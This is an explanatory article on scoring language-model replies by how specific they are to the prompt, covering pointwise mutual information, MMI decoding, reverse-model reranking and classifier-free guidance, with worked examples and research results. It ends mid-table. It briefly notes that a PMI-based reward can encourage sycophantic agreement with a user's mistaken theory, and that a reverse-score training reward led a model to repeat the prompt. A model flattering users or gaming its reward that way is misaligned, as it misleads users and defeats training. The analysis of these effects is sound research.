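# Rewarding language model responses for being specific to their prompt

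## Why models give generic answers, and how to measure dependence on the prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, it produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some responses, such as "I don't know" or "It depends on your situation", would suit almost any prompt. One way to discourage them is to reward a response for being specific to its prompt, scoring it by how much more probable it is with the prompt than without it. Researchers have used this score both in training and in decoding, which turns the model's output into words.

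Developers first train a model by next-token prediction, adjusting it over large amounts of text to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. For a prompt x and a response y, the probability of the whole response, p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response. This training fits the model to how often people say things, including the replies they give to nearly everything.

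The effect was clear in early conversational systems. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and listed its highest-scoring replies. For "what is your name", the top three were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir.", with average log-probabilities of −0.91 or −0.92. "Oh, my god!" came fourth, and "My name is Robert" ranked much lower, at −1.55. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" ranked first at −0.79, "I'm fine" was second, and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64.

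Li and colleagues attribute this partly to frequency. In their subtitle data, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know", which is a lot for such a varied collection. Specific answers also divide the probability among themselves. Suppose nine in ten speakers give their age when asked, spread evenly over sixty ages, and the rest say "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1.5%, while "I don't know" has 10%. A system that picks the single most likely reply would therefore never state an age, even though one that drew replies at random from this distribution would do so nine times in ten.

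### Pointwise mutual information

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a prompt and a response is

PMI(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of the response averaged over all prompts. PMI is zero when the prompt makes no difference to the response's probability and negative when the prompt makes it less likely. The quantity is symmetric: it also equals log p(x|y) − log p(x), so it measures how much easier the prompt is to guess for someone who sees only the response. Speech-recognition researchers were using mutual information as an objective by 1986, and Li and colleagues brought it to conversation as a replacement for likelihood.

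Invented numbers for "How old are you?" show the difference (all logarithms here are natural).

| Reply | Probability with the prompt | Probability over all prompts | Log-probability with the prompt | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.08 | −2.30 | 0.22 |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.04 | 0.0004 | −3.22 | 4.61 |

"I don't know" has the higher likelihood, but PMI ranks "Twenty-five" first because the prompt raises its probability a hundredfold and barely changes the probability of "I don't know."

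Li and colleagues also put a weight λ on the second term and chose replies by log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), which is plain likelihood at λ = 0 and PMI at λ = 1. The two replies tie when log(0.10/0.04) = λ log(0.08/0.0004), or 0.916 = 5.298λ, so the specific reply wins once λ exceeds about 0.17. A small weight is enough because the generic reply is 200 times as common overall but only 2.5 times as likely after this prompt.

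A good reason to keep the weight λ small is that PMI limits how high a common reply can score, however well it fits the prompt. No probability exceeds 1, so PMI can't exceed −log p(y), which is low when y is common. If the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.95 after this prompt, its PMI would be 2.47, and "Twenty-five", with a probability of 0.04, would still have a higher PMI. With λ below about 0.60, "I don't know" scores higher.

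Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average of PMI over prompts and responses. It describes a model together with a set of prompts, not a single response. It is never negative, although individual PMI values can be, and it is zero only when the model has the same distribution of responses for every prompt.

Often the interesting dependence is on one part of the input. Conditional mutual information is the average dependence between two things with a third held fixed. Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, writes it, for two phrases a and b on either side of a query q, as the average of

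log [ p(a, b|q) / ( p(a|q) p(b|q) ) ].

Conditional mutual information ranges from zero to the smaller of the two phrases' conditional entropies. Entropy, the average of −log p, measures how unpredictable something is. In one of Cukier's examples, the query is "and", and the word "bread" before it carries information about "butter" after it. In another, the query is "looked", and knowing whether the subject was "he" or "they" doesn't help predict "up" or "down", so the value is zero. The value is also zero when the query alone determines one of the phrases, as "Carpe" determines "Diem". For a prompt, let q be the question and a another part of the prompt, such as the user's opinion. The conditional mutual information between a and the response y, given q, is then the average of log p(y|a, q) − log p(y|q). This is the relevant quantity for sycophancy, where the response depends on the user's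 opinion.

### What to subtract

Nobody can compute p(y) exactly, because it is an average over every possible prompt. Its value also depends on the collection of prompts. The 0.0004 in the example is about right if one prompt in a hundred asks for an age and "Twenty-five" is very rare elsewhere. If every prompt asked for an age, p(y) would be 0.04 and the PMI of "Twenty-five" would be zero.

Every practical method therefore replaces p(y) with a stand-in, the baseline distribution. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) mostly scores the response with an empty user message. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) averages each text's probability over all the prompts in the same training batch. The four main choices of baseline measure different things.

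| Baseline distribution | How to obtain it | What a high score means | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Score the response after an empty user message (Oyama and colleagues) | The prompt as a whole made the response likelier | An answer with no question is an odd input, and its probability may be odd too |
| Other prompts | Average the response's probability over mismatched prompts (Wang and colleagues) | The response fits this prompt better than the others | The result depends on the set of prompts, and each one adds computation |
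| A neutral version of the prompt | Remove or rewrite one part, such as the user's opinion | The altered part made the response likelier | Somebody has to decide what counts as neutral |
| A weaker model | Score the response under a smaller model with the same prompt | The stronger model favours the response more than the weaker one does | Both models have the prompt, so the difference is not PMI and a generic response can score well |

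Averaging over mismatched prompts comes closest to the definition of PMI, but it is unreliable with small samples. If one prompt in a hundred asks for an age, about 90% of random ten-prompt samples will contain no such prompt, and the estimated PMI of "Twenty-five" will be far too high. The batch method of Wang and colleagues underestimates PMI instead. It includes the true prompt in the average, so the estimate for a whole text cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.16 for 64 prompts.

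It also matters whether the average is taken before or after the ratio. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) calls a reply generic if it fits many contexts equally well, and proposes measuring this by the average ratio between the reply's score in the real context and its score in randomly sampled others. PMI instead averages the reply's probability over prompts first, then divides by that average. Suppose "Twenty-five" has a probability of one in a million after each of the 99 prompts that do not ask for an age. The average ratio is then about 39,600, while PMI's ratio is about 100. The average ratio comes almost entirely from prompts to which nobody would give that answer anyway.

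Oyama and colleagues compared the first two baselines by computing the average PMI of 26 models on 9,691 prompt-response pairs, once with the empty prompt and once with ten shuffled prompts per response. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69. These results reasonably support using the empty prompt, which takes less compute, to compare models. They offer less support for using it to rank candidate responses to a single prompt, because averaging over thousands of pairs hides errors on individual pairs.

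In their figures for one 8-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised the log-probability of a response by 97.3 on average, and this increase is the PMI. PMI adds up over tokens, so longer responses tend to have higher PMI, and some methods divide it by length. Likelihood and PMI can change in opposite directions. In the same table, a later version of that model, trained further on preference data, gave the responses a log-probability 24.0 lower on average, while the average PMI rose by 2.4.

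Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, instead asked models to state the PMI or the probabilities needed to calculate it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, both released in 2025, on 500 pairs from each of three datasets where the true PMI can be calculated from counts of human answers. In the word-association dataset, for example, 94% of people who see "shove" respond with "push", compared with 0.05% across all cue words, which gives a PMI of 7.54. Asking for the PMI directly usually worked less well than asking separately for p(y|x) and p(y). Claude Sonnet 4's best rank correlations with the true PMI were 0.71 on word association, 0.58 on emotion labels for Reddit comments and 0.78 on judgements of whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another.

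In the first two datasets, most of the variation in PMI comes from p(y), and errors in estimating p(y) limited accuracy most. Woodrow and Piech's method gives the model a few candidate answers plus an "other" option when it estimates p(y|x). When they replaced the estimated p(y) with the true one, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on word association and from 0.57 to 0.65 on emotions. The answers in these datasets are short labels with known frequencies, which are easier to handle than a paragraph of advice.

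Woodrow and Piech also tried a case with no true values to check against. A teacher had written summaries of what each of 100 programming students understood, and they tested whether a score would rank the teacher's summary above a generic one that could describe any student. Their method did so in 88.0% of comparisons when the test was to pick out the code the summary came from. A mutual-information score computed from the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model did so in only 27.3%, well below the 50% expected by chance. So a score meant to reward specificity can favour generic text if it is computed from poor probabilities.

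### Specificity and diversity

Complaints that models "all sound the same" run together two properties. Specificity is how much responses differ between prompts. Diversity is how much they differ between samples for one prompt. A standard identity, which Wang and colleagues use to separate them, is

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

The total variety of a model's responses, H(Y), is the sum of their specificity, which is the mutual information I(X;Y), and their diversity, H(Y|X). Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two possible replies. A model that always gives the first reply to the first prompt and the second reply to the second has a specificity of log 2, or about 0.69, and zero diversity. If the model instead picks either reply with equal probability whatever the prompt, its specificity is zero and its diversity is 0.69, so the total variety is unchanged.

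Wang and colleagues observed behavior similar to the coin-tossing model's in language-model agents during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Before acting, some agents began to write reasoning that varied from sample to sample but hardly depended on the input, which the researchers call template collapse. Entropy, which is usually used to monitor training, did not reveal the problem because it measures only H(Y|X). Across their experiments, a mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while entropy measures had slightly negative correlations, from −0.11 to −0.14. Chat replies differ from reasoning traces, but entropy would miss the same problem in them.

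The best-known evidence of sameness in recent chat models is about how little their responses to the same request vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

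In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the central number on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with an average of 0.805, but disputed what it means. Two responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, already score about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 looks extreme when compared with pairs of responses to different prompts, which score about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues themselves now describe these random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

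Some convergence remains after the correction. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' sample 80.5% of metaphors about time used a river. The river is a very old human metaphor, and whether people would give more varied answers is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small attempt to collect human answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

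Neither study shows that current models are generic in the sense that PMI measures. If anything, the results suggest the opposite, since similarity is high within a prompt and very low between prompts, as expected from a specific model with little diversity. But this evidence is limited because embeddings capture topic far more than manner. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two responses to different prompts were hardly more alike when they came from the same model (0.111) than when they came from different ones (0.109). A model could give the same stock advice in every answer, changing only the subject words, and still look specific by this measure.

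### Generic, evasive and sycophantic answers

A generic response is one that would be about as likely after many other prompts. An evasive response avoids the question, with or without good reason. "I don't know" is often both, but a response can easily be one without the other. "I can't advise on mixing those two medicines" is evasive, but its PMI is high because it could hardly follow any other prompt. "Yes" may be a direct and correct answer, but it is so common that its maximum PMI is low. Penalising generic text will therefore catch only evasions that use stock phrases.

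Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, also has generic and prompt-specific forms. "What a great question!" fits any prompt, so it has low PMI. Agreement with a user's particular mistaken theory depends heavily on the prompt, so a reward based on PMI against an empty prompt encourages it.

PMI measures only the dependence between prompt and response. Suppose "A hundred and six" has a probability of 0.0001 after "How old are you?" and 0.000001 over all prompts. Its PMI is 4.61, the same as that of "Twenty-five", though it is 400 times less likely as an answer under the model. Both replies would also be false coming from a chatbot, despite their high PMI. Oyama and colleagues point out more generally that a strong association between prompt and response does not make the response appropriate.

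Galetzka and colleagues classify the demands on a reply using the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxims, the rules that cooperative speakers follow. They treat informativeness as separate from truth and relevance. In one of their examples, somebody asks when *Pulp Fiction* came out and is told that Uma Thurman is a very popular actress. The reply is fluent, informative and consistent with the facts supplied, but it doesn't give the year. A question about a film she starred in would presumably make this reply much more likely than usual, so its PMI would still be high.

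## Choosing replies by mutual information

Maximum mutual information (MMI) decoding chooses the response with the highest weighted PMI instead of the one with the highest probability. The name comes from speech recognition, where Bahl and colleagues used the criterion in 1986 to train hidden Markov models, the statistical models that then matched sounds to words. In 2015, Li and colleagues trained ordinary likelihood models and applied the criterion only when choosing a reply. This avoided the difficulty of adapting it to neural network training and let them change the weight λ without retraining the models.

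### Two forms of the same score

The first form is the weighted score from the previous section, log p(y|x) − λ log p(y). It needs a model that predicts the response from the prompt and a language model that predicts responses without one. Bayes' theorem leads to a second form. In logarithms, it states that

log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y).

Substituting the right-hand side for log p(y) in the first form gives

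(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) − λ log p(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't affect the ranking. Dropping it leaves

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y).

This form replaces the penalty on common responses with a reward for responses that make the prompt easy to guess. The response "I don't know" reveals little about the question, while "Twenty-five" narrows it down a great deal. The two forms would always pick the same response if the probabilities were exact, but real models only estimate them, and the two forms fail in different ways.

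### How garbled text can win

The term −λ log p(y) rewards any improbable text, whether it is specific or just garbled. Suppose that a garbled reply to "How old are you?", such as "Twenty old five am", has a probability of 0.000001 with the prompt and 0.000000001 over all prompts. The reply contains number words, so the prompt makes it a thousand times more likely. Its PMI is therefore 6.91, well above the 4.61 of "Twenty-five". The table shows the weighted scores for three values of λ, using the invented probabilities from the previous section for the other two replies.

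| Reply | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −2.05 | −1.04 | −0.03 |
| "Twenty-five" | −2.44 | 0.69 | 3.82 |
| "Twenty old five am" | −11.74 | −3.45 | 4.84 |

The garbled reply has the same score as "Twenty-five" when log(0.04/0.000001) = λ log(0.0004/0.000000001), or 10.60 = 12.90λ, and scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.82. "Twenty-five" scores higher than "I don't know" from about 0.17, so the safe range for this prompt is wide. But the range differs for every prompt, and developers usually set one λ for all of them.

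Li and colleagues argued that in theory this shouldn't happen with λ below 1, because the first term should always lower the score for bad grammar more than the second raises it. That would be true if garbling lowered log p(y|x) and log p(y) by the same amount. In the example it lowers the first by 10.60 and the second by 12.90, so the argument fails. In practice, they found that decoding did pick ungrammatical replies to which the conditional model had given too high a probability. A search through a huge number of possible replies is likely to find such errors.

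The second form gives the garbled reply the same advantage in theory. But Li and colleagues used it to rerank replies that the likelihood model had already generated, so a reply with a one-in-a-million probability would rarely be among them.

### The two algorithms

For the first form, which Li and colleagues call MMI-antiLM (for "anti-language model"), the remedy was to penalise only the early words. Because log-probabilities add up over words, they could subtract the terms for the first K words and ignore the rest:

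log p(y|x) − λ [ log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(y_K|y₁ … y_{K−1}) ].

They penalized only the opening words of a reply for two reasons. First, these words largely determine how a sentence continues, so a penalty there does most to prevent a stock reply. Second, the prompt influenced their network less as the reply grew, and ungrammatical stretches tended to appear late, especially in long sentences. Reducing the penalty gradually worked no better than cutting it off suddenly.

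The score can be computed after every word, so it can guide the search directly. They used beam search, which repeatedly extends each unfinished reply by one word and keeps a fixed number of the best results (here 200). They also added a bonus for length.

The second form, MMI-bidi (for "bidirectional"), can't score a reply while it is being generated, because p(x|y) can only be computed for a finished reply. Li and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary beam search with the likelihood model to produce a list of complete candidates. A second network, trained on the same conversations with prompts and replies swapped, then scored how well each candidate predicted the prompt. They chose the candidate with the best combination of forward score, reverse score and length bonus. They tuned the weights on held-out conversations, and the two models usually ended up with about equal weight.

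### What the first experiments found

Li and colleagues tested both methods on Twitter conversations and film dialogue. For Twitter, they trained on 23 million conversational snippets from the summer of 2012 and tested on 2,114 more. For film, they trained on subtitles and tested on 2,000 exchanges from scripts, which identify the speakers. They measured BLEU, a machine translation score based on the short word sequences an output shares with human replies. They also measured variety, as the number of different adjacent word pairs (bigrams) divided by the total words generated.

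| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct bigrams | Film BLEU | Film distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
| MMI with a penalty on early words | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| MMI by reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

Reranking did best on Twitter, and the early-word penalty did best on film dialogue. Reranking improved BLEU on film dialogue by 12.5%, which the paper misprints as 28.2%, about a third of the gain from the penalty. Four stock replies, including "Oh my god" and two that began with "I don't know", made up 32% of the baseline's output on film dialogue. Reranking probably gained less there because it could only choose from candidates the baseline had generated, while the penalty changed the search itself.

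The model still gave some odd replies with the early-word penalty. Asked "How old are you?", its top three replies became "Twenty-eight.", "Twenty-four." and "Long." Its first choice for "What is your name?" was "Blue!" A random sample of its film replies is also mixed. To "How much time do you have here?" it answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." instead of the baseline's "I don't know." But to "I'm losing my grip" it answered "I'm the only one in the world", which is less generic than the baseline's reply but not much better as an answer.

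Human judges also preferred the reranked replies on Twitter. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 prompts, and the average gain over the likelihood baseline was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The gain over greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, was 0.08. But Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation, so the result shows that people could see the added specificity, not whether they would have preferred it without that instruction. In separate ratings of overall quality, the reranked replies averaged 3.84 out of 5, but no other system was rated this way.

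The Twitter test set also favoured MMI. Its compilers chose conversations partly because they were relevant and interesting, so a dull reply was less likely to match the human ones. This affects both the BLEU scores and the human comparison.

One comparison is evidence against treating variety as the goal. An older system built on phrase-based machine translation had more distinct bigrams (0.351) than either MMI method, but it lost to MMI reranking by 0.29 in the human comparison, even though the judges were looking for specificity.

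### When every candidate is generic

Reranking can only choose among the replies the first model generates. If the list for "How old are you?" contains only "I don't know", "I don't know!" and "I'm not sure", reranking by the reverse score will select the least generic of the three, and even a better reverse model could not add an age. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, observe that reranking after decoding is sometimes too late to make much difference.

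Beam search makes this worse because its candidates often share most of their words. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation, reports that candidates often differ only in punctuation or small changes of word form. Li modified the search to rank the continuations of each unfinished reply and subtract from their scores a penalty that grows with rank. For example, if the search extends "he" to "he is" and "he has", and "it" to "it is" and "it has", the lower-ranked "he has" and "it has" lose more than "he is" and "it is". More of the surviving replies then have different beginnings.

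Random sampling is another way to get a varied list of replies. If each sample has probability q of being specific, the chance that at least one of N independent samples is specific is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 5%, that chance is 56% with sixteen samples and 96% with sixty-four. For q = 1%, it is 15% with sixteen and 47% with sixty-four. Reranking is therefore useful when a model occasionally produces good specific answers, but when it almost never does, reranking takes many more samples or doesn't help.

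### Moving the idea into training

The alternative is to train the model to write more specific replies. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) objected that MMI decoding left training unchanged and that its hand-picked weight made the objective differ from true mutual information. Their method trains the model to maximize a lower bound on mutual information.

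Swapping prompt and response in the identity from the previous section gives I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which seeing the response reduces uncertainty about the prompt. Calculating H(X|Y) requires the true probability of each prompt given the model's own responses, which nobody knows. A backward model q(x|y) can estimate it. On average, no such model can give the actual prompts a higher log-probability than the true distribution does, so

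I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + the average of log q(x|y).

H(X) depends only on the prompts, which training doesn't change, so raising the average of log q(x|y) raises the bound. MMI decoding uses the same reverse score to choose among a model's outputs, but here it is used to train the model. The bound is loose if the backward model is poor, and Zhang, Galley and colleagues feared that the backward model might also become bland, predicting the same prompt from many different responses. They therefore built a second, dual version, which trains the forward and backward models together.

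The "adversarial" in the name refers to another objective. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human replies from generated ones by how closely each matches the prompt, and the generator learns to reduce that difference. This objective is meant to make replies varied, while the mutual-information term is meant to make them informative. The results on 2,000 test prompts from Reddit were as follows.

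| Method | BLEU | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.153 |
| MMI reranking | 1.87 | 0.127 |
| Adversarial training alone | 1.83 | 0.199 |
| Adversarial training with mutual information | 2.04 | 0.205 |
| Dual version | 1.93 | 0.220 |
| Human replies | – | 0.616 |

Most of the added variety came from the adversarial part. Adding mutual information raised BLEU but barely changed the share of distinct bigrams. On a Twitter collection, it raised BLEU from 0.62 to 0.85 while the share of distinct bigrams fell from 0.102 to 0.092. This fits the earlier distinction between specificity and diversity. On Reddit, MMI reranking produced less varied bigrams than plain likelihood, while Li and colleagues had found the opposite on Twitter. Its effect on variety therefore depends on the model and the data.

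Human judges saw only small differences. Seven judges compared the replies to each of 600 prompts, rating informativeness and relevance separately. The dual version beat MMI reranking by 51.6% to 48.4% on informativeness and tied with it on relevance. The simpler version was statistically indistinguishable from reranking. Reranking beat plain likelihood by 51.0% to 49.0% on informativeness and 51.8% to 48.2% on relevance. These margins are significant but very small, and human replies still beat the dual version by 61.5% to 38.5%. The dual version needed 3.5 times the baseline's computing time to train and the simpler one 2.5 times, which is a lot of extra computation for so little improvement over reranking.

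### Scoring larger models by how well the response predicts the prompt

Later researchers mostly went back to reranking. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a conversational model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, after removing many bland replies from the data. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt from a version with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A backward model of the same size scored how well each reply predicted the prompt, and they kept the reply with the highest score. They also tried using this score as a training reward, but the model learned to repeat the prompt.

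Across 2,000 prompts with three judges each, people preferred the reranked replies to the plain model's by 52% to 40% on relevance and by 54% to 41% on informativeness, with the rest ties. The share of distinct bigrams rose from 26.3% to 45.6%, while BLEU fell slightly. However, reranking may not explain all of these gains. The reranked replies averaged 17.2 words against 12.2, and longer replies have more room for information. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also describe the plain model's output as greedy, so some of the added variety probably came from sampling. The judges even preferred the reranked replies to human ones, by 48% to 43% on relevance, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute to erratic human replies and internet jokes that the judges didn't know.

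*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly what the reverse score measures, and found it clearly better than the forward score at recognising which reply belongs to which prompt. One task was to pick out the real replies to a Reddit comment from an equal number of random ones. The reverse score was right 77.5% of the time and the forward score 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%. With one real reply among 20 candidates from a set of everyday dialogues, the figures were 45.7% and 17.6%.

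The reverse score was almost no help in predicting which of two generated replies people would like. It agreed with human judges in 54.8% of cases, and the forward score agreed in 53.9%. A ranker that Gao and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes and replies, combined with a test of how human a reply looked, reached 79.2%. The 54.8% is close to the earlier DialoGPT result of 52% to 40%, which is about 57% to 43% without ties. When most candidates are on topic, their specificity explains only a little of what people prefer.

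Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, applied reverse scoring to a general-purpose assistant. They trained a model on text with its tokens in reverse order, so it reads the end of a text first and predicts what came before. For each of 805 questions, they sampled 16 answers from Gemini Pro 1.0 and kept the one that made the question most probable under the reversed model. GPT-4 then compared the chosen answer with an answer of its own. The win rates below are adjusted for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

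| How the answer was chosen | Adjusted win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| A single answer, without reranking | 24.38% |
| Gemini's own forward score | 27.05% |
| Forward score from a separate model | 24.27% |
| Reverse score from an ordinary model with a suitable instruction | 29.19% |
| Reverse score from the model trained on reversed text | 32.44% |

The separate forward model had the same design and training data as the reversed one, so the difference of about eight points between them comes from the direction of reading and scoring. The advantage was smaller for answers from Mixtral 8x22B, where the reversed model reached 31.84%, compared with 31.95% for an ordinary model scoring in reverse and 30.74% for Mixtral's own forward score. The standard error of the unadjusted win rates was about 1.2 points, so the gain over Mixtral's own score could be noise.

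Yerram and colleagues also explain why the two directions have different effects. Rewarding a model for its own log-probability, while keeping it close to its original distribution, gives an optimal distribution proportional to p(y|x)^(1+α), where α sets the strength of the change. This makes likely answers even more likely, as lowering the sampling temperature does. Rewarding the model for the reverse score instead gives a distribution proportional to p(y|x) p(x|y)^α. Taking logarithms gives the second MMI formula with α = λ/(1 − λ), so α = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

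Yerram and colleagues add a proof for a simplified setting where a model makes mistakes by confusing similar questions. Asked for the capital of Austria, it might answer "Canberra". Given "Canberra", a reverse model would assign probability to a question about Australia and none to the one about Austria, so the wrong answer would be rejected. The proof assumes that similar questions have very different answers, and Yerram and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions may not hold in practice. It also covers only one kind of error. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" identifies its question as clearly as the correct answer does, so a reverse score gives no basis for rejecting it.

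Reverse scoring has a practical advantage for long answers. It always sums over the tokens of the same prompt, whereas forward scoring sums over the tokens of each answer, which makes candidates of different lengths hard to compare. Yerram and colleagues mostly tested short questions with long answers and left other kinds of task to future work.

The same approach applies to programming, where the prompt is an instruction and the response is a program. Coder-Reviewer adds the probability of the instruction given the program to the usual forward score. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, CodeRSA, in which a model writes a new instruction describing what each candidate program does, then scores every program under every new instruction. The new instructions act as mismatched prompts, and they allow a finer comparison than random prompts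 would because they are much closer to the original.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried the second MMI formula on mathematics. They trained reversed models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, then trained them further on mathematical reasoning. For each problem, a forward model wrote 64 solutions, and they used the combined score to pick one. With QwenMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from 16.7% with greedy decoding to 23.3%, a gain of two correct answers out of 30. On another set of 500 problems, it rose from 78.0% to 80.8%, while choosing one of the 64 solutions at random gave 73.9%.

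These gains show that the combined score carries information about correctness, but not how much the reverse score contributes. Yin and colleagues compared the combined score only with greedy decoding and random choice, not with the forward score alone on the same 64 solutions or a vote for the most common final answer. Their proof that the method penalises invented reasoning assumes that such reasoning makes the problem harder to reconstruct, which is what needs to be shown. This does happen in one of their examples, where a candidate solution ignores the fact that a download has to start again and receives a lower reverse score. An arithmetic mistake in a solution that uses every fact in the problem would be much harder to detect from the reverse score.

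The method also needs one pass of the reverse model for each candidate, or 64 per problem, in addition to generating the solutions. Yin and colleagues tried scoring unfinished solutions step by step to discard bad ones early. With another model, OpenMath2, this did slightly better than reranking complete solutions on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, the AIME, it scored 6.7%, compared with 10.0% for greedy decoding and 16.7% for reranking. They suggest that in long derivations the search discarded partly correct solutions too soon.

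## Classifier-free guidance: amplifying the prompt at every token

Reranking only helps if the model has already written a specific response. Classifier-free guidance makes the response more specific to the prompt while the model is writing it. At every token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

### Origins in image generation

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Users can ask for a category, such as a breed of dog. In 2021, diffusion models produced varied images, but generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced better-looking ones. Dhariwal and Nichol, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), suspected that this was partly because GANs could trade variety for quality, and they gave diffusion models the same option with classifier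 guidance. This method uses a second network, a classifier that recognises categories in noisy images. At each step, the classifier's gradients show which small changes would make the requested category easier to recognise, and the sampler shifts the image in that direction. A single number sets the size of the shift.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier because training one took extra work and because they worried that following its gradients might raise image-quality scores only by fooling the similar classifiers used to compute them. They trained a single diffusion model to make predictions with and without the category by hiding the category in a random share of the training examples. At each step, they took the prediction with the category and added w times the difference between the two predictions. This difference can replace the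 classifier because, by Bayes' theorem, the probability of a category given an image is proportional to p(image|category)/p(image).

### The formula for text

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the method over to language models. Their formula starts from the responses a model would give without any prompt and reweights each one by how well it predicts the prompt:

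p̂(y|x) ∝ p(y) · p(x|y)^γ.

By Bayes' theorem, p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). Dropping p(x), as in the previous section, leaves

p̂(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^γ / p(y)^(γ−1).

The exponent γ is the guidance strength, equal to w + 1 in Ho and Salimans's notation. At γ = 0 the prompt has no influence, and γ = 1 is ordinary sampling. The logarithm of the right-hand side is log p(y|x) + (γ − 1) PMI(x, y), so γ > 1 adds a bonus for PMI to the ordinary log-probability.

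Dividing the logarithm by γ gives log p(y|x) − (1 − 1/γ) log p(y), which is the first MMI formula with λ = 1 − 1/γ. A guidance strength of 1.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3, and a strength of 3 to λ = 2/3. Pure PMI (λ = 1) would require an infinite γ. In the earlier example, "Twenty-five" scores higher than "I don't know" once γ exceeds about 1.21, and the garbled "Twenty old five am" scores higher than both once γ exceeds about 5.6.

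The match holds for ranking responses but not for sampling them. MMI decoding searches for the single highest-scoring response, so dividing every score by γ doesn't change the result. Guidance is usually used to sample responses, and the extra factor of γ then widens the gaps between scores, as a lower sampling temperature does.

### One step with three tokens

To generate text, Sanchez and colleagues apply the formula to each token in turn. The score of a token t, given the text so far, is

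log p(t | prompt, text so far) + (γ − 1) [ log p(t | prompt, text so far) − log p(t | text so far) ].

The sampler then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, which amounts to multiplying each token's ordinary probability by a power of the ratio between the two predictions. Suppose the model is about to write the first word of a reply to "How old are you?" and its vocabulary has only three tokens.

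| Token | Without the prompt | With the prompt (γ = 1) | Ratio | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.959 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| "Twenty" | 0.040 | 0.28 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| "Long" | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

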